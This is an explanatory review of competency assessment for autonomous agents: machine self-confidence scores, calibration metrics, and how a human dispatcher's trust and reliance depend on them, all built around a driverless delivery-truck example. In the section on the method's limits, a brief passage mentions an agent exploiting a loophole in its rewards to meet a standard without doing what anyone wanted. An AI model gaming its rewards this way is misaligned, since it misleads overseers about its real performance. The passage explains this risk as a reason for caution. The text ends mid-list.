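# Competency assessment for autonomous agents and human decisions to rely on them

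## What competency assessment is and why reliance depends on it

Competency assessment means estimating how well a robot or software agent can do a given task, under given conditions, to a set standard. The estimate helps a person decide whether to hand over the task, watch closely, take control or refuse. Roboticists and computer scientists work on how to compute the estimate, while psychologists and human-factors researchers study what people do with it.

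Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) work through one such decision in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. A driverless truck has to carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Sensors along the roads give uncertain readings of where the gang is. The truck can drive straight to the customer and risk capture, or spend time locating the gang first. A human dispatcher can approve the run or cancel it before it starts. The dispatcher doesn't know the truck's software in detail and can't steer the truck, so the decision depends on what they can find out about how the run is likely to go.

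The *agent* is the set of algorithms, models and data that makes the truck's decisions, including the approximations its designers built in. The truck is part of the *context*, along with the road network, the sensors, the onboard processor, the weather, the starting positions and any constraints on the run. An *outcome* is anything about the run that someone wants to measure, such as the delivery time, the number of interceptions, the number of damaged doughnuts or the truck's courtesy to other road users. The *evaluator* is whoever judges the agent. Here that is the dispatcher, but it could also be the bakery's owner, a city official or the agent itself. When the agent judges itself, the process is called *self-assessment*. The evaluator compares the outcomes with a *competency standard*, such as a latest arrival time or a minimum rate of successful deliveries.

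*Competency* is how well the agent can meet that standard on this task in this context. A *competency report* is a statement of that competency given to the dispatcher as a number, a label or a sentence.

Competency in this sense can change while the software stays the same. A tighter deadline, for example, lowers it. Swapping the doughnuts for bread hardly affects it, as Israelsen and colleagues point out, but a late demand to save fuel or avoid potholes may affect it a lot if the designers didn't plan for one. Their example of a specific report gives a range of 80 km, a load of 200 kg, a top speed of 50 km/h and sensors that work between 0 and 30 °C. A report that the truck "navigates the city safely" averages over those conditions, so the dispatcher has to guess whether today's run resembles the average.

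The evaluator can assess competency at different times, for different decisions. Before the run, the dispatcher must decide whether to approve it, and the agent can rely only on simulations from its own model of the world. During the run, news of a closed road may require a new estimate, and the agent can compare its predictions with its sensor readings. After the run, the record of what happened can help show whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

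The dispatcher most needs the estimate made before the run, but that estimate is also the most prone to error. If the agent's model of the gang is wrong, its simulated runs will be wrong in the same way, and so will its report. Israelsen and colleagues, who call their method for computing such reports machine self-confidence, therefore distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency. Only a comparison with real or independently simulated outcomes can show the gap between the two. DARPA, the US defence research agency, required this comparison in a programme on the subject.

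### Trust and reliance

When the report reaches the dispatcher, they form an attitude toward the truck and either approve or cancel. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research in psychology, sociology and engineering, uses *trust* only for the attitude and *reliance* only for the behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A person's beliefs about the machine influence this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

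Trust and reliance often do not go together. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust, so an overworked dispatcher could approve a truck that he or she does not much trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers treat well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure both in much the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a system's advice. Such counts are evidence of reliance, but less clearly of trust.

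People can rely on a machine too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these errors *misuse* and *disuse*, terms the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of a machine that could have helped. They also described *abuse*, which is automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

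False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is. For example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. They will learn to ignore the alarm even though it is right 99% of the time. Warnings of low competency have the same problem when failures are rare.

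Lee and See attribute misuse and disuse partly to a mismatch between a person's trust and what the machine can do. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. Trust that falls short of them, which Lee and See call distrust, is *undertrust* in this report. They also describe *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the truck can do produces a small change in how much the dispatcher trusts it. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts or modes of a system. For example, the dispatcher might trust the truck's steering but doubt its estimate of where the gang is. *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows changes from one moment or situation to the next, as when the dispatcher trusts the truck less on an afternoon when a sensor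 has overheated. A dispatcher whose trust is about right on average could still approve the wrong runs because that trust lacks resolution or specificity.

Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust of that quality: the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A dispatcher who cannot inspect the software has too little information about its process and needs some substitute.

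Israelsen and Ahmed (2019), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, survey the possible substitutes, which they call *assurances*. An assurance is any property or behaviour of an agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. Engineers who certify systems use the word for structured evidence that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call these "hard" assurances and set them aside because users can seldom relate to them or use them to adjust their trust in the moment. "Soft" assurances, such as explanations, displays and competency reports, are meant for the user. They are meant to show whether the agent can do a task as the user intends, more than how it does the task.

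Under this definition, an assurance need not be true. A pleasant voice counts if it raises trust, and so does a carefully tested probability. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore want designers to focus on what users do with the agent and to treat what users say about their trust as a poor guide. They cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their reliance on the system did not rise with it. Self-reported trust seems easier to change than behaviour, but it is through behaviour that misplaced trust leads to harm.

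### Judging an agent by watching it

The dispatcher could watch the truck for a week instead of relying on a report, but might learn less than from watching a human driver. People who drive well in traffic can usually also read a map, notice a closed road and ask for help, so an employer who has seen them drive well can fairly assume the rest. Writing about the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that generalising from performance to competence in this way fails with AI programs, because a program's competence can be far narrower than that of a person who performs equally well.

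Many human abilities rest on general capacities that serve across a range of tasks, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) explains, so a person's success at one task is evidence of how well they will do others. Making the same inference about a machine that may lack those capacities is a fallacy of composition, because the observer treats competence in one part of a field as competence in the whole. In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

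Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out what the habit can cost. Let $t(x,f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $h(x|f)$ be the share of its work that people give it in the form of question $x$. Its success rate in use is then

$$\sum_x h(x|f)\,t(x,f(x)).$$

The first factor depends on what people believe about the model. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But users who see that the first is limited will give it only arithmetic, while users who assume the second is good at math will also give it single-variable calculus, so the more capable model will make more mistakes in use.

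Vafa and colleagues ran a small comparison to test whether people judge other people's competence better than that of language models. Participants saw one answer to a high-school chemistry question or logic puzzle, from either a person or a model, and estimated the chance that the same source would answer another question correctly. Across 585 pairs of questions, their estimates matched the accuracy of people better than that of models. People's accuracy was higher when participants were more confident in them, but for models the relation was unclear. The result directly supports Brooks, though it comes from two narrow subjects and from models that are now several generations old.

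People do learn something about a tool's reliability from watching it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the tool's success rate to stay the same would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore seem to have under-reacted to the differences in failure rate, since their average bids varied by only 6 cents instead of 20. This looks like poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, although caution about risk and doubts about writing a good prompt could account for some of it.

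The same experiment produced a result that fits less well with Brooks. If people judged the tool as they would a person, failures on the simplest diagrams should have alarmed them most. But average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange pattern of errors may not trouble people much if they can see it clearly, as they probably could with ten diagrams sorted by difficulty. A dispatcher who watches a truck for a week may not see the pattern in its errors, so the truck's own estimate is still useful if it is a good one.

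### Calibration and discrimination

Checking an estimate requires an outcome that someone can score. In the delivery run, the truck either arrived in time without capture or did not. Benk and Sokol warn that many decisions are harder to score. In their example, an AI tool correctly recommends a path to a hiker as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter when a storm breaks, slips and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate, but the hiker had asked about the wrong thing. The measures below apply where the evaluator has already decided what counts as success.

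In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot succeeds on 90% of easy routes and 30% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One version of its software reports a 60% chance of success before every run, while another reports 90% on easy routes and 30% on hard ones.

Both versions are *calibrated*, which means that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Runs given a 60% chance succeed 60% of the time, and the same holds for 90% and 30%. (Lee and See use the word differently, for the fit between a person's trust and a machine's capability.) Only the second version has *discrimination*, the ability to rank runs that will succeed above runs that will fail. If the dispatcher requires a success rate of at least 80%, they will cancel every run under the first version, including the easy ones. A dispatcher who fully believes the 60% will overtrust the robot on every hard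 route, where its real chance of success is 30%, and undertrust it on every easy one.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a perfect score is 0. The first version scores $0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times(0-0.6)^2=0.24$. The second scores 0.09 on easy routes and 0.21 on hard ones, or 0.15 overall. If a run's true chance of success is $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. This is lowest when $p=q$, so an agent can't expect a better score by reporting a probability above or below its actual estimate. The score does not measure how well the robot drives, as Israelsen and colleagues note, so a robot that always fails and always reports a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score.

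The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first version gives every run the same number, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. For the second version, 100 easy and 100 hard runs yield 120 successes and 80 failures, which form 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. In 6,300 of these pairs, the success was on an easy route and the failure on a hard one, so the report ranks them correctly. Another 3,000 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore $(6{,}300+1{,}500)/9{,}600$, or about 0.81.

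*Expected calibration error* measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts the runs into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed success rate. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. Both versions score zero. The measures can disagree, as they do for a third version that reports 99% on easy routes and 60% on hard ones.

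| Report before each run | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% easy, 30% hard | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% easy, 60% hard | 0.195 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The third version is badly overconfident, but its AUROC does not reflect this because the ranking of the routes has not changed. This version even has a better Brier score than the calibrated 60%, because it separates the easy routes from the hard ones.

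Expected calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. A robot might report a 30% chance of success on easy routes and 90% on hard ones when the true rates are the reverse. If it ran equal numbers of each and the evaluator put all the runs into one bin, the errors would cancel and the calibration error would be zero. With a separate bin for each reported value, it would be 0.6.

Brier scores and AUROC also depend on the mix of tasks, so comparing them across experiments is risky. If the second version is sent out only on easy routes, it will report 90% every time. Its Brier score will improve from 0.15 to 0.09 and its AUROC will fall from 0.81 to 0.5, even though the robot and its software are the same.

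## How an agent computes a statement about its own competency

An engineer can write a robot's competency reports in advance. Andrew Hutchins and colleagues, who coined the term *machine self-confidence* in 2015, had designers set a system's confidence values using their own expertise, then displayed the values to the person in charge. This approach requires someone to foresee every situation. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise a method that avoids this requirement, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The agent computes the values itself from information it already has after setting up and solving its task. Experts still choose the formulas, but they no longer fill in a value for every scenario.

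Israelsen and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in their 2025 article. They contrast it with using programs to check whether each of the designers' assumptions still holds, for example that the truck fits on every road. A sophisticated agent depends on so many assumptions that the checks could need more computing power than the task itself, and designers can't list every way an assumption might fail. The agent can also succeed when an assumption is false. For example, the truck may be slower than its designers assumed and still get through because the gang's motorcycles break down.

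Factorized Machine Self-Confidence evaluates the combined effect of an agent's assumptions on its predicted results. The agent compares these results with the competency standard, and a wider margin above the standard gives a higher score. Engineers reason similarly when they give a beam a factor of safety.

Israelsen and Ahmed compare the goal of robot self-assessment to what a Kalman filter does. This algorithm estimates a quantity such as an aircraft's position from noisy readings, and also computes how large its own error is likely to be. Engineers can check that error estimate against simulations in which they know the true position. A robot's self-assessment would be as trustworthy only if it reflected how well the robot's models and algorithms fit the task.

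### The truck's task as a decision problem

The method was built for agents that plan with a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It lists the possible states of the world and the actions open to the agent, and gives the probability of each next state after each action and a number called the *reward* for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

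For the doughnut truck, a state is the positions of the truck and the gang on the road network. At each step the truck can go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is. The outcome is uncertain because the gang's moves are uncertain and the truck may not end up on the road it chose. Israelsen and colleagues set illustrative rewards of −100 for each step on the road, +1,000 for reaching the customer and −1,000 if the gang catches the truck. They also assume that the roadside sensors always show where the gang is. Otherwise the truck would have to plan with probabilities about the gang's position, which would make the problem harder to solve.

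A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a *solver* is the algorithm that searches for a good policy. The solver tries to maximise the expected total reward, usually with a discount on rewards that come later. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, the value of starting in state $s$ is

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

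With $\gamma=0.95$, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its face value.

One solver, *value iteration*, is guaranteed to find the best policy, but it has to go through every state and action repeatedly until its estimates settle. On a network with 45 intersections, the truck and the gang can occupy 45 × 45 = 2,025 combinations of positions. A computer can handle that easily, but the number multiplies with every variable a designer adds, such as fuel or traffic. *Monte Carlo tree search* considers only states that the truck can reach from where it is now. It simulates sequences of moves up to a fixed depth, and its plan tends to improve the longer it runs, so a truck that has to decide quickly may act on a rough plan.

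### The five factors

Each of the five factors is a score for a different part of this process. The table adapts Israelsen and colleagues' questions and examples to the delivery run.

| Factor | Question | Example of a change that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Does the decision problem express what the dispatcher wants? | The software is unsure how to turn the dispatcher's instructions into rewards |
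| Model quality | Do the probabilities match the real roads and the real gang? | The model divides time and space more coarsely |
| Solver quality | Is the policy a good one for this model? | The solver runs fewer simulations |
| Outcome assessment | Does the policy lead to acceptable results? | The dispatcher sets a tighter deadline or adds a detour |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs suggest? | The truck did badly on the same roads before |

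Only outcome assessment and solver quality have full implementations. Both take the decision problem as given and assess how well the agent solves it. The other factors concern the problem itself or evidence from outside it, and it is much less clear what to measure for them and what to compare the measurements with.

Model quality is the closest to having a formula. The truck could log its states and actions and test statistically how probable that log is under its model. But the truck has no log before its first delivery in a new city, and standard tests don't cover models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network.

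Alignment with user intent has two parts, which Israelsen and colleagues call correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would. Existing techniques that infer people's preferences from their choices could help measure this. Coverage is whether the decision problem contains everything the user cares about. If the problem has no variable for damaged doughnuts, no choice of rewards will make the truck drive more gently to protect them. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage. One difficulty is that infinitely many decision problems can describe the same task equally well, and a good measure would have to give them all the same score.

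Past experience is meant to supply facts that the model leaves out. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush at spots that are hard to escape. The truck's designers may not have foreseen this, but another delivery company may have already experienced it. A formula would have to specify how much that company's report, which concerns a different vehicle on different roads, should change the truck's score for today's run. Israelsen and colleagues discuss possible uses of this kind of evidence but don't provide such a formula.

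Israelsen and Ahmed explain that when researchers studied outcome assessment and solver quality, they held the other factors at their ideal levels. A high outcome score for the truck therefore means that the run should go well if the software has understood the dispatcher and has a correct model of the roads and the gang.

There is also no settled way to combine the factors into one number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting them side by side or giving the lowest as a worst case. An average could hide a fatal weakness, such as a wrong map, which makes even a perfect plan of little use.

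### Why the agent's own reward total is a poor report

The truck already computes an expected total reward, so it might seem simplest to report that. One problem is that an average says nothing about the spread of results. Consider two hypothetical trucks, leaving discounting aside:

- The *steady truck* always arrives after eight steps on the road, for a total of 1,000 − 800 = 200.
- The *risky truck* arrives after only two steps in two runs out of three, for a total of 800. In the third run the gang catches it on its first move, for a total of −1,000.

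The risky truck's average is (800 + 800 − 1,000)/3, which is also 200. The risky truck loses its load a third of the time, but a dispatcher who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either truck.

The size of the total is also arbitrary. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the expected total rises from 200 to 2,000. According to Israelsen and colleagues, designers adjust rewards until the agent behaves as they want. The resulting numbers help the solver choose between actions, but a dispatcher can't tell from them whether a total of 200 is good.

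Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge the results with a separate formula, called a *meta-utility*. It plays no part in choosing the truck's actions, so the evaluator can set a standard in terms that matter to them, before or after the solver runs.

Israelsen and colleagues considered taking the formula from cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, typically give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and overweight the chance of extreme results. The theory would suit a report meant for people, but it requires curves that describe how a particular person weighs gains, losses and probabilities, and these are hard to obtain. The researchers instead chose a simpler ratio that financial analysts use to compare investments. It still separates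 gains from losses at a reference point.

### Outcome assessment step by step

The agent first simulates the task many times with its chosen policy and records an outcome $z$ for each run, such as the total undiscounted reward. It then uses these outcomes to estimate their probability distribution, $f(z)$.

The evaluator then sets a minimum acceptable outcome, $z^*$. If $z^* = 0$, the truck must reach the customer within ten steps without being captured, because the penalties for ten steps exactly cancel the reward for delivery.

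Next, the agent computes how far the runs exceed the minimum on average, counting any run below it as zero. This is the *upper partial moment*, or UPM. The *lower partial moment*, or LPM, is the average shortfall, with any run above the minimum counting as zero:

$$\text{UPM}=\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)f(z)\,dz,\qquad \text{LPM}=\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)f(z)\,dz.$$

The ratio of the upper partial moment to the lower partial moment (UPM/LPM) is 1 when excess and shortfall balance, approaches 0 when shortfalls dominate, and grows without limit as shortfalls disappear.

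Since a scale with no upper end is hard to read, the last step maps the ratio to a score from −1 to 1. In its simplest form, the outcome assessment is

$$I_O=\frac{\text{UPM}/\text{LPM}-1}{\text{UPM}/\text{LPM}+1}=\frac{\text{UPM}-\text{LPM}}{\text{UPM}+\text{LPM}}.$$

Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which outcomes of −5 and 25 are equally likely and the minimum acceptable outcome is 0. The average excess is half of 25, or 12.5, and the average shortfall is half of 5, or 2.5. The ratio of excess to shortfall is 5, so the score is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 2/3.

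The numerator, UPM − LPM, is the average outcome minus the minimum. The denominator is the average distance from the minimum in either direction. The sign of the score depends only on whether the average outcome is above the minimum, and the spread of outcomes affects only the score's size. With a minimum of 0, the steady truck never falls short and scores 1. The risky truck has an average excess of 533 and an average shortfall of 333, so it scores 200/867, or about 0.23.

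Israelsen and colleagues would ideally like the outcome score to rise if and only if the solver finds a policy with a higher expected reward. Taken literally, this condition would require two policies with the same expected reward to get the same score, but the score is meant to distinguish such policies. The condition makes more sense as a rough check that better planning doesn't usually lower the score.

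Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the truck's task on one road network, using the best possible policy. The outcomes fell into two clusters, deliveries and captures, with slightly more captures, and the score was below zero. No other policy could do better on average, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions. They then ran the best policy on three networks of decreasing difficulty. On the hardest, the truck could not avoid capture and scored −1. It scored higher, though still low, on a network with a few routes to the customer, and higher again on one with several routes and ways to escape.

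Using the reward total as the outcome also mixes speed with safety, and the dispatcher may care about both. A truck that dodges the gang for twelve steps and then delivers the doughnuts earns 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, which counts as a shortfall even though the load is safe. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score in this example measures competency at arriving quickly. The agent can instead compute separate scores for speed and safety, or rank classes of outcomes from worst to best. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies the ranking approach, a variant called generalized outcome assessment, to an aircraft.

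### From a score to a word

Hutchins and colleagues had shown their hand-coded values on what they called a Trust Annunciator Panel. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The label in the sentence came from the outcome score:

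| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | very bad |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | bad |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | fair |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | good |
| 0.75 to 1 | very good |

The 2022 paper gives the formula for the score in a different form, so the examples here apply the 2022 labels to the 2025 formula. The case with outcomes of −5 and 25 has a score of 2/3, which is labelled "good" even though half of the runs fall below the minimum. The table below adds the two trucks and two more invented cases.

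| Outcomes relative to the minimum | Share of runs that meet it | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +200 (steady truck) | 100% | 1 | very good |
| +800 in two runs out of three, −1,000 in the third (risky truck) | 67% | 0.23 | fair |
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 | good |
| +5 in 99% of runs, −100 in 1% | 99% | 0.66 | good |
| +500 in 1% of runs, −1 in 99% | 1% | 0.67 | good |

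The last three agents get almost the same score and the same label, yet one meets the minimum 99% of the time and another only 1% of the time. Israelsen and colleagues note that a moderately positive score could mean either likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a very large gain.

The labels are ambiguous even with the explanations Conlon and colleagues gave. They explained that "good" means the robot believes it will exceed the user's expectations, and "fair" means an equal chance of exceeding them or falling short. But under the 2025 formula, the risky truck is "fair" with two successes in three runs, while an agent with an equal chance of success and failure can be "good". A person who reads "good" as "will probably succeed" could therefore rely on the wrong agent even if the robot calculated the label correctly.

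If the agent can only succeed or fail, it can ignore the size of each gain or loss and divide the probability of meeting the minimum by the probability of missing it. This is called the *Omega ratio* in finance. If the probability of success is $p$, the same mapping to a scale from −1 to 1 gives $2p-1$, so the score is a rescaled probability of success. The risky truck then scores 0.33 and the fifty-fifty agent scores 0, which reverses their order.

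The Omega version is also easier to test, because an evaluator can compute a Brier score for it. A score of 2/3 from the partial moments doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so it can't be checked in this way. Israelsen and colleagues prefer the partial moments for general use because the Omega ratio can't distinguish a small shortfall from a large one. That preference is reasonable when the size of a loss matters to the evaluator, but the probability is more useful to a dispatcher who wants to know how often the doughnuts will arrive.

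A score of 1 means only that no simulated run fell below the minimum, whether the runs cleared it narrowly or by a wide margin. The score also depends on how many runs the agent simulates. The robot in the 2022 study ran 100 simulations for each layout. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 runs will fail and the robot will report the highest possible score.

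### Solver quality

Outcome assessment tests the agent's policy but doesn't show whether a better one was available. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) use the example of an athlete to explain the difference between outcome assessment and solver quality. A very capable athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome score. A weak and naive athlete may misjudge the chances altogether.

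Ideally, the agent would compare its policy with the best possible one, but if it had that policy, it would use it. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the agent's everyday solver, the *candidate*, with a *trusted solver* that may use far more time, memory and processing power than the truck has on board.

Two solvers may represent the same task quite differently, which makes their policies hard to compare directly. For example, value iteration gives an action for every state, while tree search covers only a small part of them. A policy can also cover every state and still be bad, so counting the states each policy covers doesn't help much. Israelsen and colleagues chose to compare the distributions of total reward, because simulating any policy produces one.

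Running the trusted solver before every delivery would lose the time saved by using a faster one, so the designers run it in advance on a set of training tasks and record the mean and spread of its rewards on each. They then train a *surrogate model*, such as a neural network, to predict these figures from features of the task. Computer scientists had already used a similar approach to predict how long an algorithm would take on a new problem. Once in use, the truck simulates its own policy, uses the surrogate to predict the trusted solver's rewards on the same task, and compares the two.

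The comparison starts with the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. This distance doesn't show which solver has the higher average reward, so the formula also records that. It then scales the result by the range of rewards seen in training. For example, two solvers with average rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no spread have a Hellinger distance close to 1, but the difference is trivial if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000.

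The final score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means that the candidate does as well as the trusted solver, a lower score means that it does worse, and a higher score means that it does better. This scale is deliberately different from the outcome assessment scale, where 1 is the highest score, so a dispatcher who sees both has to remember which scale each score uses.

Israelsen and colleagues tried the comparison on two road networks, using versions of tree search that looked different numbers of moves ahead. They simulated every solver directly, so they didn't need the surrogate. On a network of 13 intersections, where the trusted solver looked nine moves ahead, depths of six to ten did about equally well, and depths of one to three did much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, only depths of 22 and 28 came close to it. Depths of seven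 and ten, which would have been adequate on the smaller network, did very badly on this one.

The shallowest solver on the large map looked only one move ahead but scored 0.83, better than expected. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers that looked slightly further ahead detected the danger and made the truck delay, which added penalties for loitering. More planning doesn't always improve the result, and the solver score can reflect this, while a simple count of moves would not.

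For the trials that used a surrogate, Israelsen and colleagues trained it on 341 randomly generated networks. The surrogate took only two inputs, the number of intersections and the probability that the truck moves in the direction it chooses. They acknowledge that other features probably matter, such as how close the gang is to the customer at the start. They also describe each reward distribution only by its mean and standard deviation, which is a poor summary when the runs form two clusters, deliveries and captures.

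A more basic difficulty is that the score is less informative when the trusted solver is worse. The 2018 paper says that the trusted solver "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal", and that it will probably perform very poorly on some tasks. If it performs poorly on today's network, a candidate that matches it will score 1 and still be a bad choice. A score well above 1 is a sign that the trusted solver is weak for that task.

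### When a bad plan looks like a hard task

The two scores are most useful together. Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver before its policy had settled on the easiest of their three road networks, which had several routes to the customer. Every simulated run then ended below zero, and the outcome score was −1, a correct forecast for that policy. But the finished policy had done well on the same roads, so the failure was caused by the planning, not the task.

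A dispatcher who sees only the −1 would probably cancel the run, as they would on a network where capture is certain. If they also saw a low solver score, they would have reason to give the truck more computing time before deciding. If the score were close to 1 and the trusted solver were strong, more planning would be unlikely to help, and the dispatcher could reasonably cancel the run or relax the deadline.

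The dependence between the two scores is mostly one-way. A poor policy changes what the outcome score means, but a low outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver score. Both scores depend on the quality of the model, and the agent has no full measure of that quality. Israelsen and colleagues regard this ordering as a partial safeguard, because someone who doubts the model can also question a high outcome score. Until someone implements a measure of model quality that works before the first run, the dispatcher has to question the model.

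### Limits of the method

The method relies heavily on predicting the full range of outcomes. An agent that plans with a model can generate these predictions by simulation, which takes more computation as the number and length of the runs increase. *Model-free* agents learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without building a model of what will happen next. Israelsen and colleagues say the predictions are much harder to obtain for these agents.

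Simulations from the agent's own model also can't reveal the gap between its perceived and actual competency. Israelsen and colleagues plotted the outcome and solver scores for the 341 networks and marked whether one simulated delivery on each had succeeded. Deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high, as expected if the scores are useful. However, the deliveries took place in the same kind of simulation that had produced the scores, so the plot doesn't test the scores against real roads or a real gang.

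The competency standard has to come from outside, and the score can be very sensitive to it. The steady truck always takes eight steps, so it scores 1 against a deadline of ten steps. If the dispatcher shortens the deadline to seven, the score drops to −1. Israelsen and colleagues expect that making sure evaluators know enough to set sensible, unbiased standards could be a major undertaking. Defining the standard by the agent's own rewards is also risky, because an agent that exploits a loophole in those rewards may meet the standard without doing what anyone wanted.

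The method assesses an agent's decision-making but assumes that its perception is accurate. In the simplified delivery task, the truck always has the gang's correct location. A real truck would rely on sensors that can miss a motorcycle or raise a false alarm, and its scores would not account for those weaknesses even if its planning were excellent. Israelsen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards a broader one, and say that it remains unclear how to combine their scores with separate checks on a robot's perception.

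## What a calibrated statement leaves out for the person deciding

A dispatcher who knows a run's exact chance of success still has to decide whether that chance is high enough. The answer depends on what success, failure and cancellation are worth. Suppose that a successful delivery is worth 1, a failed one costs 4 because the gang takes the load, and a cancelled run is worth 0. If the chance of success is $p$, approving the run is worth on average

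$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-4)=5p-4.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8, so the dispatcher should approve runs with more than an 80% chance of success and cancel the rest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a general formula for this threshold. When cancelling has a fixed value, it reduces to

$$p^*=\frac{\text{value of cancelling}-\text{value of failure}}{\text{value of success}-\text{value of failure}}.$$

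The threshold falls to 50% if a failure costs 1 and rises to 99% if it costs 99. If a failure costs 4 but each cancellation annoys a customer and costs 0.5, the threshold is 70%. The same report of 75% can therefore justify approval in one business and cancellation in another. A dispatcher can't compare a label such as "good" with a threshold without knowing which probabilities the label covers.

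### A calibrated average over wet and dry roads

A hypothetical robot reports an 85% chance of success before every run. It succeeds on 95% of runs on dry roads and 75% of runs on wet ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The report is calibrated, since 85% of all runs succeed. A dispatcher who believes the report and approves any run with a chance of success above 80% will approve every run, including those on wet roads, where the chance is only 75%.

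| Road | Report | Actual success rate | Average value of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 85% | 95% | 0.75 |
| Wet | 85% | 75% | −0.25 |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 0.25 |

The dispatcher expects to gain 0.25 per run and does, so the overall results show no sign of a problem. But half of the approvals are mistakes, because believing the calibrated report leads the dispatcher to overtrust the robot on wet roads. Over 100 runs the dispatcher gains 25, but would have gained 37.5 by approving only the 50 dry runs.

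How much the missing distinction matters depends on the cost of failure:

- Below 3, even the wet runs are worth approving, so the dispatcher loses nothing by not knowing about the rain.
- Between 3 and about 5.7, the dispatcher approves wet runs that they should cancel.
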